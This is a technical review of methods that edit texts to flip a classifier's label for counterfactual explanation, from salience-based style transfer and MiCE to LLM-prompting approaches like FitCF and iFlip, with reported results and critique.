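The chicken example comes from *Delete, Retrieve, Generate* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2018), a paper on style transfer, which means rewriting a sentence in a different style or sentiment while keeping its content. Many label-flipping programs grew out of that work. The programs below date mostly from 2018 to 2023. Researchers now often prompt a large language model to write the whole edit, but many of their prompts still separate finding the important words from replacing them.

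### Phrases from the target class

The simplest source of replacements is a collection of texts that already have the target label. Li and colleagues count how often each phrase of up to four words occurs in each class, and compute a ratio that they call salience:

salience = (count in target class + λ) / (count in other classes + λ)

With λ = 1, a phrase that occurs 40 times in positive reviews and 3 times in negative ones has a salience of (40 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 10.25. Adding λ to both counts prevents division by zero and keeps rare phrases from scoring too high. For example, a phrase that occurs once in positive reviews and never in negative ones scores only 2.

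Phrases whose salience is above a threshold count as markers of the class. Li and colleagues chose the thresholds mainly by looking at the resulting lists, and settled on 15 for Yelp reviews and 5.5 for Amazon reviews. A phrase with a salience of 10.25 would count as a marker on Amazon but not on Yelp. The program uses the lists to delete markers of the old class and insert markers of the new one.

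Salience can be misleading because it depends only on counts. *Mask and Infill* (2019) reports that "he did a" scored 26.0 as a positive phrase on Yelp, though it expresses no opinion. The paper's remedy was to filter the phrase list with a classifier. Unequal class sizes also skew the scores, so a neutral phrase would tend to score about 1.5 instead of 1 on the Yelp training set, which had 270,000 positive sentences and 180,000 negative ones. Like similarity to a class average, salience contains no information about the model being explained.

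To find a marker that fits the context, Li and colleagues retrieve a similar sentence from the target class:

retrieved sentence = argmin d(content of x, content of x′), for x′ in the target class

"Content" means the words left after the program deletes the markers. The distance d depends either on how many words the two sentences share, with rare words counting more, or on how far apart their embeddings are. For "The chicken was", the closest negative sentences are probably also about food, so they are more likely to supply "bland" than "rude".

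The researchers tried several ways of using the retrieved sentence and had people rate the results from 1 to 5. Returning the whole sentence gave good grammar (4.2 on Yelp) but often changed the subject (2.7 for content). Pasting its markers into the gaps kept more of the content (3.9) but damaged the grammar (3.0). The best method gave the remaining words and the retrieved markers to a neural network, which wrote a new sentence. It succeeded on all three of grammar, content and sentiment for 29 percent of the Yelp sentences, compared with 24 percent for a similar network that received the target label instead of the retrieved markers. People doing the same task succeeded 75 percent of the time.

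The human edits also showed a limit of choosing which words to replace before choosing the replacements. People sometimes kept a sentiment word and changed the word next to it, turning "below average" into "above average".

### Antonyms and gradients

Replacement words can come from antonym lists, which need no training texts. WordNet, a database of English words and their relations, can supply "bad" to replace "good". Wang and colleagues note that this approach suits only tasks that depend on word meaning. Swapping in antonyms would not turn a sports headline into business news, for example.

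Some researchers compile lists of replacements by hand. REP-SCD, a program for financial texts, uses lists of words for each label. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2021) point out in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* that such lists are hard to extend to tasks like multiple-choice questions, where the possible answers differ from one question to the next.

HotFlip, an adversarial method from 2018, instead uses the classifier to choose the new word. If e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the old and new words and F is the score for the target class, then

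estimated change in F = (e_new − e_old) · ∂F/∂e_old

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, with e_old = (1, 0) and e_new = (0, 1), and the gradient is (−2, 1). The estimate is (−1, 1) · (−2, 1) = 3, so the swap should raise the score. A single gradient calculation gives an estimate for every word in the vocabulary at every position. But the estimate can be wrong, because gradients describe only tiny changes to the input.

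HotFlip combines swaps by beam search. It keeps a fixed number of the best partial edits, extends each by one swap, keeps the best results, and repeats. In *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, Pope and Fern (2021) found that the details of this search matter a great deal. On short film reviews, HotFlip failed to flip 37 percent of the labels from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, when run with its default settings, which its inventors designed for changing single letters. When Pope and Fern widened the beam from 10 partial edits to 100 and made the extensions of each partial edit change different positions, failures fell to 7.1 percent. HotFlip never checks whether a new word makes sense in the sentence, so its edits often read badly.

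### Masked language models and the target label

A masked language model proposes words that fit the surrounding text, but in "The film was ___", "good" and "bad" fit equally well. *Generative Sentiment Transfer via Adaptive Masking* (2023) objects that plain masked models account for context but not for the wanted sentiment. The rest of the text can also favor the old label. In "The chicken was ___ and the waiter was rude", the second half makes a negative word more likely.

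One solution is to give the model the target label. AC-MLM, the model in *Mask and Infill*, adds an embedding of the label to the embeddings of the words, so it estimates p(word | context, label) instead of p(word | context).

*LEWIS* (Reid and Zhong, 2021) uses language models to produce training data for an editor. It first uses a classifier's attention weights to find the words that carry the style, and replaces them with empty slots, as in "I had a SLOT time". Language models then fill the slots to produce pairs of sentences with the same content but different styles. An editor trained on these pairs can insert, replace and delete words in several places at once. It did better than earlier editors that changed one stretch of text at a time.

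Ordinary masked models put one token in each blank, so they can't replace one word with three. The model in *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer with Padded Masked Language Models* (2020) chooses how many tokens to insert. It also finds the words to replace, so it needs no separate attribution method.

### MiCE

These style-transfer programs are designed to produce sentences that people would assign to the new class. MiCE, by Ross and colleagues, is designed to change a particular classifier's output and uses that classifier throughout.

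MiCE first trains an editor, T5, a language model that can fill a blank with several words. For each training text, MiCE computes the gradient of the label's score with respect to each token's embedding, then sums the absolute values of the gradient's entries to get the token's attribution score. It masks the highest-scoring 20 to 55 percent of tokens and puts the label in front of the text. By learning to restore the missing words, the editor learns which words go with which label. Training with the true labels or with the classifier's own predictions gives similar results.

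To edit a new text, MiCE puts the target label in front instead of the current one. It again masks the tokens with the highest scores, but now uses binary search to choose what share to mask, between 0 and 55 percent. The first attempt masks 27.5 percent of the tokens, and the editor writes 15 versions. If the classifier gives any of them the target label, the next attempt masks 13.75 percent. Otherwise, it masks 41.25 percent. Four attempts narrow the share to a range of about 3.4 percentage points.

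If none of the versions flips the label, MiCE keeps the three with the highest probability for the target class and starts another round from each, up to three rounds in total. In a later round, the editor may therefore have to generate 3 × 4 × 15 = 180 versions, and the classifier has to label each one. One edit of a film review took about 15 seconds on average.

Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on film reviews, newsgroup topics and multiple-choice reading questions. They also tried random masks and an editor without the special training. Each cell below gives the share of labels flipped, then the edit size as a share of the original words.

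| Version | Film reviews | Newsgroups | Reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient masks | 100%, 17.3% | 99.2%, 26.1% | 91.5%, 33.1% |
| Random masks | 100%, 25.7% | 96.8%, 37.8% | 79.9%, 44.0% |
| Untrained editor | 99.5%, 36.0% | 94.1%, 41.8% | not tested |

On film reviews, random masks also flipped every label, but the edits were about 50% larger. Gradients made a big difference to the flip rate only on the reading questions. Ross and colleagues describe the random masks as a change to the editor's training, so the comparison mainly shows that an editor learns more from restoring important words. It is weaker evidence of how much attribution scores help when editing a new text.

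The target label has a similar effect. MiCE changed 17.3 percent of the words in film reviews when it used labels in both training and editing, and 36.9 percent when it used none. Using labels only in training (32.7 percent) or only in editing (36.2 percent) helped much less. The flip rate was above 99 percent in all four cases. The search makes so many attempts that it nearly always finds an edit that works, and better guidance makes that edit smaller.

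For 76 of the reviews, people had also made edits that flipped the classifier's label. People changed 14.9 percent of the words and MiCE changed 17.9 percent, but MiCE changed only about 30 percent of the words that people changed. Ross and colleagues don't consider this small overlap a failure, because the people were trying to change the review's true class. MiCE could sometimes flip the label of a glowing review just by changing its rating from 7/10 to 4/10.

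### TIGTEC, with one sentence from start to finish

MiCE rewrites many words at once. The program described by Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2023), in *TIGTEC*, replaces them one at a time, in order of importance. It scores words by the attention they receive in the last layer, or by SHAP if the classifier's internals are not available. A masked model then proposes the 50 likeliest words for the blank. This model never sees the target label, so the explained model has to pick out the useful proposals. TIGTEC ranks them by

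value = p(target class) − α · d, where d = ½ (1 − cosine similarity)

Here d is the distance between the embeddings of the edited and original texts, and α is usually 0.3. An edit is good enough when the probability of the target class reaches 1/k plus a margin, where k is the number of classes. With two classes and a margin of 0.15, the threshold is 0.65.

Suppose a classifier labels the review "The chicken was bland and the waiter was rude" negative, and the target label is positive. This example uses invented numbers and only three proposals per blank.

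1. **Score.** "Bland" has the highest attribution score, and "rude" comes second.
2. **Mask.** The text becomes "The chicken was ___ and the waiter was rude".
3. **Propose.** The masked model offers "cold", "good" and "delicious".
4. **Check.** The classifier labels each version. "Delicious" has the highest value, but its probability of 0.56 is below 0.65, so the program keeps that version and continues.
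5. **Repeat.** The program scores the new text. "Rude" now comes first, and the masked model offers "slow", "absent" and "friendly".
6. **Stop.** With "friendly", the probability is 0.97, and the program returns "The chicken was delicious and the waiter was friendly".

| Blank | Proposal | p(positive) | d | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | cold | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| First | good | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
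| First | delicious | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Second | slow | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Second | absent | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Second | friendly | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.92 |

Without the margin, the program would have stopped after the first replacement, because 0.56 is enough for a positive label. The edit would have been smaller, but half the review would still have been a complaint.

The real program usually masks each of the four most important words separately, which gives 4 × 50 = 200 proposals per round. It keeps the rejected versions in a list ordered by value and always continues from the best one, so it can return to an earlier version if a promising edit doesn't lead to a flipped label. It stops after a set number of attempts.

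Bhan and colleagues compared TIGTEC with other programs on 1,000 short film reviews.

| Program | Labels flipped | Words changed | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiCE | 99.6% | 18.0% | 81.1% |
| TIGTEC with attention | 98.2% | 4.2% | 96.8% |
| CLOSS | 97.3% | 2.3% | 95.4% |
| TIGTEC with SHAP | 92.7% | 4.5% | 96.1% |
| Polyjuice | 60.8% | 72.2% | 55.6% |

The comparison somewhat favors TIGTEC, which generated three edits per review and was judged on the one closest to the original, while MiCE and CLOSS generated only one. Still, this advantage is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 18 percent to 4 percent.

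They also tested whether the attribution scores help, using results from the runs in which they tuned the program's settings. When TIGTEC chose words at random, it succeeded 92.0 percent of the time and changed 9.4 percent of the words. With attention, it succeeded 96.2 percent of the time and changed 4.2 percent, and SHAP did about as well. The statistical evidence was strong for the difference in edit size but weak for the difference in success. As with MiCE, guidance mostly made the edits smaller. Attention was a useful guide to where to edit and took very little computation, though its value as an explanation is disputed.

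Only some of the replacements in a finished edit matter. In Bhan, Chesneau and colleagues (2023), *Enhancing textual counterfactual explanation intelligibility through Counterfactual Feature Importance*, TIGTEC made nine replacements in a negative film review, and three of them accounted for most of the effect on the classifier: "crap" became "world", "sucked" became "deserves" and "looks" became "kind". None of these pairs are opposites, and the edited review barely reads as English. Over the whole set of reviews, however, the most influential pairs included "best" and "worst", "good" and "bad", and "liked" and "hated", so TIGTEC had found many of the antonyms that a list would have supplied.

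### RELITC and the order of the blanks

When a program masks several words at once, it also has to decide which blank to fill first, because each new word changes the context for the rest. Five blanks can be filled in 120 different orders. RELITC, the program of Betti, Abrate and colleagues (2023), in *Relevance-based Infilling for Natural Language Counterfactuals*, starts with the blank where the model is most certain. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

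H = −Σ p(word) log p(word)

The program fills the blank with the lowest entropy first. If the model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1 for a blank, the entropy is 0.33. If both words have a probability of 0.5, it is 0.69. After filling the easier blank, the program runs the model again, so its predictions for the harder blanks benefit from the added context.

In other respects, RELITC resembles MiCE. It uses integrated gradients to choose which words to mask, a binary search to find how many to mask, and a BERT model trained with the label in front of the text to fill the blanks. On long Yelp reviews, RELITC changed fewer words than MiCE (12.4 against 23.9 percent) but also flipped fewer labels (94.3 against 99.9 percent). Filling the most certain blank first, instead of working from left to right, made the text slightly more fluent and hardly affected the flip rate. Training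 BERT affected the flip rate much more, since BERT without this training flipped only 74 percent of labels.

RELITC did worst on tweets that people had labeled as sexist or not sexist, where it flipped 78 percent of the labels and MiCE flipped 98 percent. RELITC succeeded 97 percent of the time when the target was "not sexist" but only 75 percent when it was "sexist". Betti and colleagues suggest that this may be because only 15 percent of the tweets were sexist. RELITC learns target-class phrases from examples, so it had fewer to learn from when the target was "sexist".

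### CLOSS and combinations of words

CLOSS, by Pope and Fern, addresses two problems at once: finding plausible words that the classifier responds to, and finding words that work together. It first adjusts the embeddings of the text, ignoring for the moment that they no longer correspond to real words. The adjustment minimises

classification error for the target class + Σ |e′ⱼ − eⱼ|

where eⱼ and e′ⱼ are the old and new embeddings of token j. The second term discourages changes, so most embeddings stay close to where they were. After each of 30 steps, a language model reads the adjusted embeddings and proposes one new word for every position. Each position ends up with 30 candidates.

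CLOSS then estimates a Shapley value for each replacement by trying it in random combinations with others:

SV(s) = average effect of combinations with s − average effect of combinations without s

Suppose there are three replacements, A, B and C, and the label flips only if the program makes both A and B. The pair AB has an effect of 1, while AC and BC have an effect of 0. The value of A is (1 + 0)/2 − 0 = 0.5, and B has the same value. The value of C is 0 − 1 = −1. Testing the replacements one at a time would give all three a score of zero. Leave-one-out has the same difficulty with "awful" and "terrible" in one review.

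A beam search then combines the replacements with the highest values and stops at the first text that the classifier gives the target label. On short film reviews with a RoBERTa classifier, CLOSS failed 4.2 percent of the time and changed 3.1 percent of the tokens. Without Shapley values, it failed 9.4 percent of the time and changed 5.7 percent of the tokens. Without the adjusted embeddings, it failed 7.3 percent of the time, but its text was more fluent, with a perplexity of 63 instead of 72. Moving the embeddings towards the target class evidently produces some words that fit the sentence less well.

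CLOSS ran the classifier an average of 558 times per review, compared with 305 for the improved HotFlip. Eight people ranked the results by grammar and put CLOSS well ahead of HotFlip. But CLOSS can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them. It sometimes turned a sentiment phrase into a non-word, possibly because it couldn't delete the phrase.

### CAT and changes of topic

A short text may have several one-word edits that flip the label, and some are more informative than others. *Let the CAT out of the bag* (Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the headline "Many technologies may be a waste of time and money, researcher says", which a classifier labels as science and technology. Replacing either "technologies" with "jobs" or "time" with "investment" changes the label to business, but after the second edit the headline is still about technologies.

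The program CAT ranks words by integrated gradients and uses an untrained BERT to propose replacements and insertions. It chooses among the proposals with 42 additional topic classifiers, for subjects such as medicine, hockey and cryptography. It gives priority to edits that clearly change at least one topic but few topics overall, and it reports those topics along with the edit. In one headline about file-swapping, replacing "File" with "Salary" changed the label to sports.

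CAT and MiCE both flipped the labels of all 500 news headlines in a test, but CAT changed 19 percent of the words and MiCE changed 42 percent. CAT took about twice as long per edit, not counting the time needed to train MiCE's editor. In two studies with 75 participants in total, people guessed the original label more accurately from CAT's edits than from those of rival programs. A version of CAT without the topics did about as well on that task, but the full version's explanations scored higher for satisfaction, so the topics seem to have helped more with satisfaction than with guessing the label.

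### A head-to-head comparison

Most of these results come from researchers testing their own programs, but McAleese and Keane compared programs that others had developed. Besides CLOSS and Polyjuice, their comparison includes HotFlip and two versions of FIZLE, a 2024 method that prompts a large language model, here GPT-4-Turbo. The naive version prompts the model for a counterfactual directly, while the guided version first has it name the important words.

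Besides the film review sentences, they used 1,000 examples from QNLI, a dataset where the classifier decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Similarity is based on edit distance and equals 1 for identical texts.

| Method | Reviews: flipped | Similarity | Perplexity | QNLI: flipped | Similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 0.86 | 653 | 88% | 0.92 | 132 |
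| CLOSS | 96% | 0.75 | 489 | 99% | 0.95 | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 0.53 | 139 | 39% | 0.69 | 80 |
| FIZLE, naive | 88% | 0.70 | 277 | 42% | 0.77 | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 85% | 0.72 | 312 | 26% | 0.85 | 80 |

CLOSS flipped the most labels on both datasets, and the methods that let a language model write freely produced the most fluent text. On film reviews, GPT-4-Turbo flipped almost as many labels as CLOSS without any access to the classifier, presumably because it can identify the words that make a review positive or negative. Its flip rate on QNLI was lower than on film reviews by half or more.

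McAleese and Keane conclude that on some datasets one can't reliably tell which tokens matter without the classifier's gradients. Pope and Fern's inspection of QNLI edits suggests why. Their classifiers seemed to rely heavily on words shared by the question and the sentence, so changing a few of them was often enough to flip the label. A search that uses the classifier can find this shortcut, while a language model given only the text is more likely to change the sentence's meaning, which may leave the shared words in place.

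The settings affect some of these numbers. McAleese and Keane used the simpler version of CLOSS, without adjusted embeddings, so the full version might flip even more labels but produce text that reads slightly worse. They also ran HotFlip with a beam of 15, whereas Pope and Fern had used 100 and flipped over 95 percent of the labels on longer reviews with a BERT classifier. HotFlip's 63 percent may therefore be due partly to the narrow search and partly to the short sentences, where a limit of 30 percent of the tokens allows only a few changes.

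## Do attribution scores help a language model rewrite the text?

In MiCE and TIGTEC, attribution scores determine which words the program can change, because everything outside the blanks stays the same. A large language model that rewrites the whole text can change any word. It usually receives the scores as a list of the highest-scoring words in its prompt, but it can leave those words alone and rewrite everything around them. The list may also add little, since the model can already identify "bland" as a word that makes a restaurant review negative.

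Attribution scores helped MiCE. When Ross and colleagues chose which words to mask by gradient instead of at random, edits to film reviews shrank by a third. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested whether a list of words in a prompt helps as much.

### Three procedures

*Guiding LLMs to Generate High-Fidelity and High-Quality Counterfactual Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2025) tests two uses of a classifier: guiding a language model before it rewrites a text, and checking the result afterwards. In the first, called classifier-guided generation, the prompt lists the quarter of the words with the largest gradients, which the model must change. The prompt also contains the text, its current label, the target label and one worked example of an edit. The model writes a single new version.

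Classifier-guided validation leaves out the word list. The model writes several versions of the text (5 for a film review, 10 for a pair of sentences), and the classifier labels them all. The procedure then returns the closest version that has the target label:

x′ = argmin d(x̂ᵢ, x), over versions with f(x̂ᵢ) = y′

Here d is the edit distance. If no version has the target label, the procedure returns the one closest to the original. Nguyen and colleagues also combine the two methods by putting the word list in the prompt and having the model write several versions.

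*FITCF* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) introduces ZeroCF and FitCF to fix a weakness of guided FIZLE, in which the language model names the important words itself. When Llama3-8B, a small model from Meta, did this for news articles, its list included words that were not in the article 64.5 percent of the time. ZeroCF gets the words from a BERT classifier instead, using plain gradients, integrated gradients, LIME or SHAP. The prompt contains a list of these words, described as words that might be important, and an instruction to make minimal changes that alter the category. It has no worked examples.

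FitCF uses ZeroCF to produce worked examples for a longer prompt:

1. Convert every text in the dataset into an embedding, and group similar texts into clusters.
2. Take the texts nearest the center of each cluster, so that the examples cover different subjects.
3. Edit those texts with ZeroCF.
4. Label the edits with BERT and discard any whose label has not changed. Choose more texts if too few examples remain.
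5. Give the model these examples, together with the new text, its important words and the target label.

For news articles, the prompt has ten examples from five clusters. BERT checks only the examples, so FitCF returns its final edit unchecked.

iFlip, the program in Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, stops as soon as the classifier gives an edit the target label. After a failed edit, the next attempt is

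x̃ₖ = rewriter(x, x̃ₖ₋₁, y, ỹ, feedbackₖ)

The rewriter gets up to five further attempts. For each one, it receives the original text, its last attempt, the original and target labels, and feedback. The feedback can be the probability of the classifier's current prediction, a list of important words, the rewriter's own critique of its last attempt, or all three. The list has ten words, or a tenth of the words if the text has more than 100. The listed words come from SHAP, LIME, gradient × input or AttnLRP, which passes the output back through the transformer's layers and divides it among the words.

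### A list of words or a choice of versions

Nguyen and colleagues tested their procedures on film reviews and on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The classifier labels each pair by whether the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The table gives the share of labels flipped.

| Texts | Rewriter | Plain prompt | Word list | Choice of versions | Both |
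|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | Llama-3.1 | 45% | 40% | 84% | 73% |
| Sentence pairs | Llama-2 | 41% | 40% | 70% | 65% |
| Sentence pairs | GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 44% | 75% | 63% |
| Film reviews | Llama-3.1 | 93% | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| Film reviews | Llama-2 | 78% | 86% | 94% | 97% |
| Film reviews | GPT-4o-mini | 94% | 97% | 99% | 99% |

On sentence pairs, the word list lowered the flip rate for every rewriter. Using the classifier to choose among ten versions raised it by 25 to 39 percentage points, partly because there were more attempts. If each attempt had an independent 45 percent chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 99.7 percent of the time (1 − 0.55¹⁰). Llama-3.1 reached only 84 percent, so some pairs must be hard to flip even with repeated attempts.

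Comparing the last two columns is a fairer test of the list, because the rewriter gets the same number of attempts in both. With the list, Llama-3.1 did eleven points worse on sentence pairs. On film reviews, Llama-2 did three points better with the list, while Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o-mini did almost the same.

Neither SHAP scores nor more examples improved the results with the word list. Llama-3.1's flip rate on sentence pairs fell from 40 to 28 percent when the list was based on SHAP instead of gradients. With ten worked examples in the prompt instead of one, the flip rate stayed at 40 percent with the list but rose to 87 percent with the choice of versions.

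With the list, the rewriters changed 70 to 75 percent of the important words in the sentence pairs, compared with at most about 40 percent without it. But they often replaced a word with a synonym. In one negative film review, GPT-4o-mini changed "try" to "consider", "look" to "glance" and "matches" to "fits", and the review stayed negative. On sentence pairs, its failed edits changed a larger share of the listed words than its successful ones did.

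Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a word that supports the current label may not matter for the target label, and that the language model may choose poor replacements. The word lists could also be too long. Their sample prompt for a film review lists 50 words that the model must change, including "movie", "kids" and "plants", but also tells it to avoid unnecessary changes. A list that covers a quarter of a long review is bound to include many words that don't affect its sentiment.

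### Why sentence pairs are harder

"Terrible" makes a film review more negative almost regardless of the rest of the text, and an opposite such as "wonderful" makes it more positive. Few words have such a consistent effect when the classifier labels a pair of sentences, because the label depends on how the two sentences relate.

In one of the sample prompts from Nguyen and colleagues, the premise describes a bearded man standing and talking on his cellphone beside a person lying in the street. The hypothesis is that one man is prone on the street and another is standing next to him. To change the label from entailment to neutral, the rewriter has to change "cellphone", "lying", "beard" and "talking", but only "lying" is relevant to the hypothesis. Replacing "lying" can also give the wrong label. If the second person is standing, the premise contradicts the hypothesis instead of leaving it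 open. An attribution score shows that "lying" matters to the current label, but not which of the other two labels a given replacement would produce.

A small change in wording may also leave the relation intact. Llama-2 altered the important word as instructed when it changed "A young man standing outside a laundromat" to "A young man stands outside a laundromat", but the premise still entailed that a man was standing.

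Sometimes the important word is in the sentence that the rewriter cannot edit. In an example from the iFlip experiments, the premise describes a ballerina on her toes and the hypothesis is "The ballerina hates this". BERT labeled the pair a contradiction, and the rewriter had to make it neutral by editing only the premise. Over five attempts it added a cityscape, a packed theater and a beach, but the label didn't change. The most influential word may well have been "hates", which the rewriter could not remove because it was in the hypothesis.

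The classifier's mistakes can also make a correct rewrite fail. For the hypothesis "The girl is outside", the rewriter moved a girl with a scooter indoors, which correctly produced a contradiction. BERT still labeled the pair neutral, then switched to entailment after a slight change of wording.

Attribution scores are also less faithful for sentence pairs than for film reviews. Removing the words that AttnLRP ranked highest lowered the probability of the predicted label by 0.76 to 0.79 on film reviews, but by only 0.07 to 0.12 on sentence pairs. The scores are therefore a much weaker guide for editing sentence pairs, the task where the rewriter most needs help.

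### Important, unimportant and random words

If listing important words helps because they are important, listing other words should help less. Wang, Wang and Feldhus tested this with OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In some runs the feedback listed random words, and in others it listed the words with the lowest attribution scores. The table gives the flip rates. The rows for the least and most important words are averages over the four attribution methods.

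| Feedback | Film reviews | News | Pairs, premise edited | Pairs, hypothesis edited | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 74.2% | 50.8% | 77.8% | 74.8% |
| Random words | 97.0% | 79.4% | 67.2% | 76.4% | 80.0% |
| Least important words | 97.2% | 75.7% | 58.1% | 76.5% | 76.9% |
| Most important words | 97.3% | 76.8% | 59.1% | 77.2% | 77.6% |
| Probability | 96.4% | 78.4% | 66.0% | 82.6% | 80.9% |
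| Written critique | 98.4% | 73.5% | 63.8% | 77.0% | 78.2% |

Random words had a higher average flip rate than any of the four attribution methods, which ranged from 74.8 to 78.9 percent. Much of that lead comes from edits to the premise, where random words raised the flip rate by 16 points. Perhaps any new list of words leads the rewriter to try a different edit, whereas without feedback it may repeat one that failed.

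Wang, Wang and Feldhus report that listing the most important words gave a flip rate 1.09 percent higher, in relative terms, than listing the least important ones. The difference in the table is less than one percentage point. For SHAP and LIME, listing the least important words did slightly better on average, although they describe the advantage of the most important words as consistent.

Some of these comparisons could hardly have shown a difference. On film reviews, OLMo2-7B needed an average of only 0.13 further attempts per text, so most reviews received no feedback. On sentence pairs, the lists were too long. For example, the premise "A woman sweeping in front of a ladder on a busy street" has 12 words, so if the program ranks only the words of the sentence it is editing, the lists of the ten most and ten least important words share at least eight.

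News articles are long enough for the lists to differ, and many needed more than one attempt. On news articles, the most important words did about one point better than the least important, and random words did better than both. The published rates suggest that each dataset had a few hundred texts, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

The better argument for the scores is that they may make edits smaller. Wang, Wang and Feldhus found that listing the most important words led to 11.02 percent fewer edits than listing the least important ones. That would fit the results for MiCE and TIGTEC, where the scores mainly made edits smaller. However, the edited texts were about equally similar to the originals in both cases, with an average similarity of 0.757 for the most important words and 0.758 for the least important.

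According to Wang, Wang and Feldhus, attribution feedback probably did poorly because the rewriters often rephrased whole sentences instead of making small changes to the listed words. The prompt may also have contributed. As printed in the paper, the prompt with the important words states that the text already has the desired label and asks for fewer edits, which makes no sense after a failed attempt. But the printed prompt for the probability feedback has the same flaw, and that feedback had the highest average in the table, so the wording cannot be the whole explanation.

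Stopping at the first success affected the flip rate much more than the choice of words did. With SHAP feedback, the flip rate on news was 80.2 percent when the program stopped as soon as an edit worked, and 60.0 percent when it continued through all its rounds. For edited premises, the rate fell from 58.7 to 34.0 percent. Later attempts often undid a successful edit. As in the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, the most useful information from the classifier was whether an edit had worked.

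### The case for word lists on news topics

News articles provide some of the best evidence that word lists help. Wang, Wang and Feldhus tested Nguyen and colleagues' word-list procedure and the plain FIZLE prompt with three rewriters. The word list flipped 51, 36 and 53 percent of the news labels, while the plain prompt flipped 31, 16 and 42 percent. The plain prompt did better when the rewriters edited premises, flipping 31, 45 and 40 percent of labels against 17, 20 and 31 percent for the word list.

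A topic is often spread over many names and technical terms, so a list may remind the rewriter of words it would otherwise miss. Both of these methods often failed because they changed only some of an article's references to a person or organization. But only the word-list procedure includes a worked example, and its edits to the news articles were further from the originals with all three rewriters. The higher flip rate may therefore be due partly to the example and partly to the bigger changes.

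Wang, Feldhus and colleagues removed the important words from FitCF and kept the rest of the procedure. They used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B as the rewriter. In the table, edit size is the edit distance divided by the length of the original text.

| Attribution method | News flipped, with words | Without | News edit size, with words | Without | Reviews flipped, with words | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
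| Gradients | 77.0% | 41.5% | 0.99 | 0.36 | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 42.0% | 37.5% | 0.33 | 0.37 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| LIME | 45.0% | 40.7% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 96.5% | 95.5% |
| SHAP | 39.0% | 37.0% | 0.34 | 0.51 | 96.5% | 96.0% |

Adding the important words to the prompt never lowered the flip rate, and words chosen by plain gradients raised it by 35.5 points on news. But the average edit distance with those words was almost as large as the article, so the model must have rewritten many articles almost completely. The other methods raised the flip rate on news by 2 to 4.5 points without making the edits larger, and SHAP made them a third smaller. This is what one would hope for from a list of important words, though the gains in flip rate are small.

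The gains may also be due to chance. If the procedure uses no important words, the four rows describe the same program and should have the same flip rate on news. Their rates range from 37.0 to 41.5 percent, a spread as large as the biggest gain from any method except plain gradients.

The worked examples had a larger effect. With five examples instead of ten, FitCF flipped only 13.5 to 18.0 percent of the news labels, 25 to 64 points fewer than with ten. This was worse than ZeroCF, which uses no examples and flipped 17 to 25 percent with the same rewriter. It is hard to explain why five examples hurt when ten help so much, unless the results depend heavily on which examples the program picks.

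### Do more faithful scores lead to better edits?

If attribution scores help because they show what drives the classifier, the most faithful scores should lead to the best edits. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues report a strong correlation between faithfulness and edit quality. They ranked their four attribution methods on each and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. On news articles, the ranking by sufficiency, a measure of faithfulness, was identical to the ranking by edit quality (τ = 1).

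Four methods can be ranked in 24 orders, so two unrelated rankings match perfectly one time in 24. Three measures of faithfulness on two datasets give six comparisons. If those comparisons were independent, the probability of at least one perfect match by chance would be 1 − (23/24)⁶, or about 22 percent. The ranking is also fragile, because LIME and SHAP have the same sufficiency on the news dataset to two decimal places.

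The flip rates do not follow the correlation closely either. With Qwen2.5-72B on news, plain gradients had the lowest comprehensiveness (0.12) but the highest flip rate.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that the scores explain BERT, while the rewriter, Qwen, evaluates the final edits. It answers yes or no when asked whether the original and edited texts belong to different classes. A word can strongly influence BERT and have little effect on Qwen, so even perfectly faithful scores for BERT might be a poor guide to flipping the label.

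Wang, Feldhus and colleagues argue that BERT and the rewriters classify texts about equally well, so BERT would probably show the same pattern. That is plausible for film reviews, where BERT was 92 percent accurate and the rewriters 90 to 95 percent. On news, however, BERT was 93 percent accurate and the rewriters only 72 to 81 percent.

Llama3-8B, the least accurate of them, also recorded the most flips on news, at least 94 percent with FitCF. The researchers suggest that Qwen2.5-72B flipped fewer labels because it understood the context better. In one of their examples, an edit replaced "Wall St.'s Nest Egg" with "The Olympics" in the headline of a story about the housing sector, but they note that the story was still about business. A less accurate judge might count such an edit as a success.

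The paper is also inconsistent about which attribution methods work best. Its abstract and conclusion favor LIME and integrated gradients, while its introduction and discussion favor LIME and SHAP. The conclusion also calls LIME and integrated gradients the most faithful methods, but in the results LIME and SHAP have the highest comprehensiveness on both datasets. The paper claims that FitCF beats ZeroCF in every setting, but with Llama3-8B and SHAP, ZeroCF flipped 98 percent of the news labels and FitCF flipped 94 percent.

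The iFlip experiments are a better test, because the same BERT classifier supplies the scores and judges the edits. Faithfulness correlated with flip rate on film reviews and news, but the correlation was weak or negative on sentence pairs. This analysis, too, compares only four attribution methods. On film reviews with OLMo2-7B, nearly every first attempt succeeded, so even a large difference in faithfulness hardly mattered. AttnLRP had a comprehensiveness of 0.76 and gradient × input had 0.05, but their flip rates were 97.8 and 97.6 percent.

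The rewriter's own knowledge may weaken the link further, because Nguyen and colleagues found that rewriters rely on that knowledge even when the classifier works differently. All the rewriters in these studies date from 2023 to 2025, and newer models may follow a list of words more closely.

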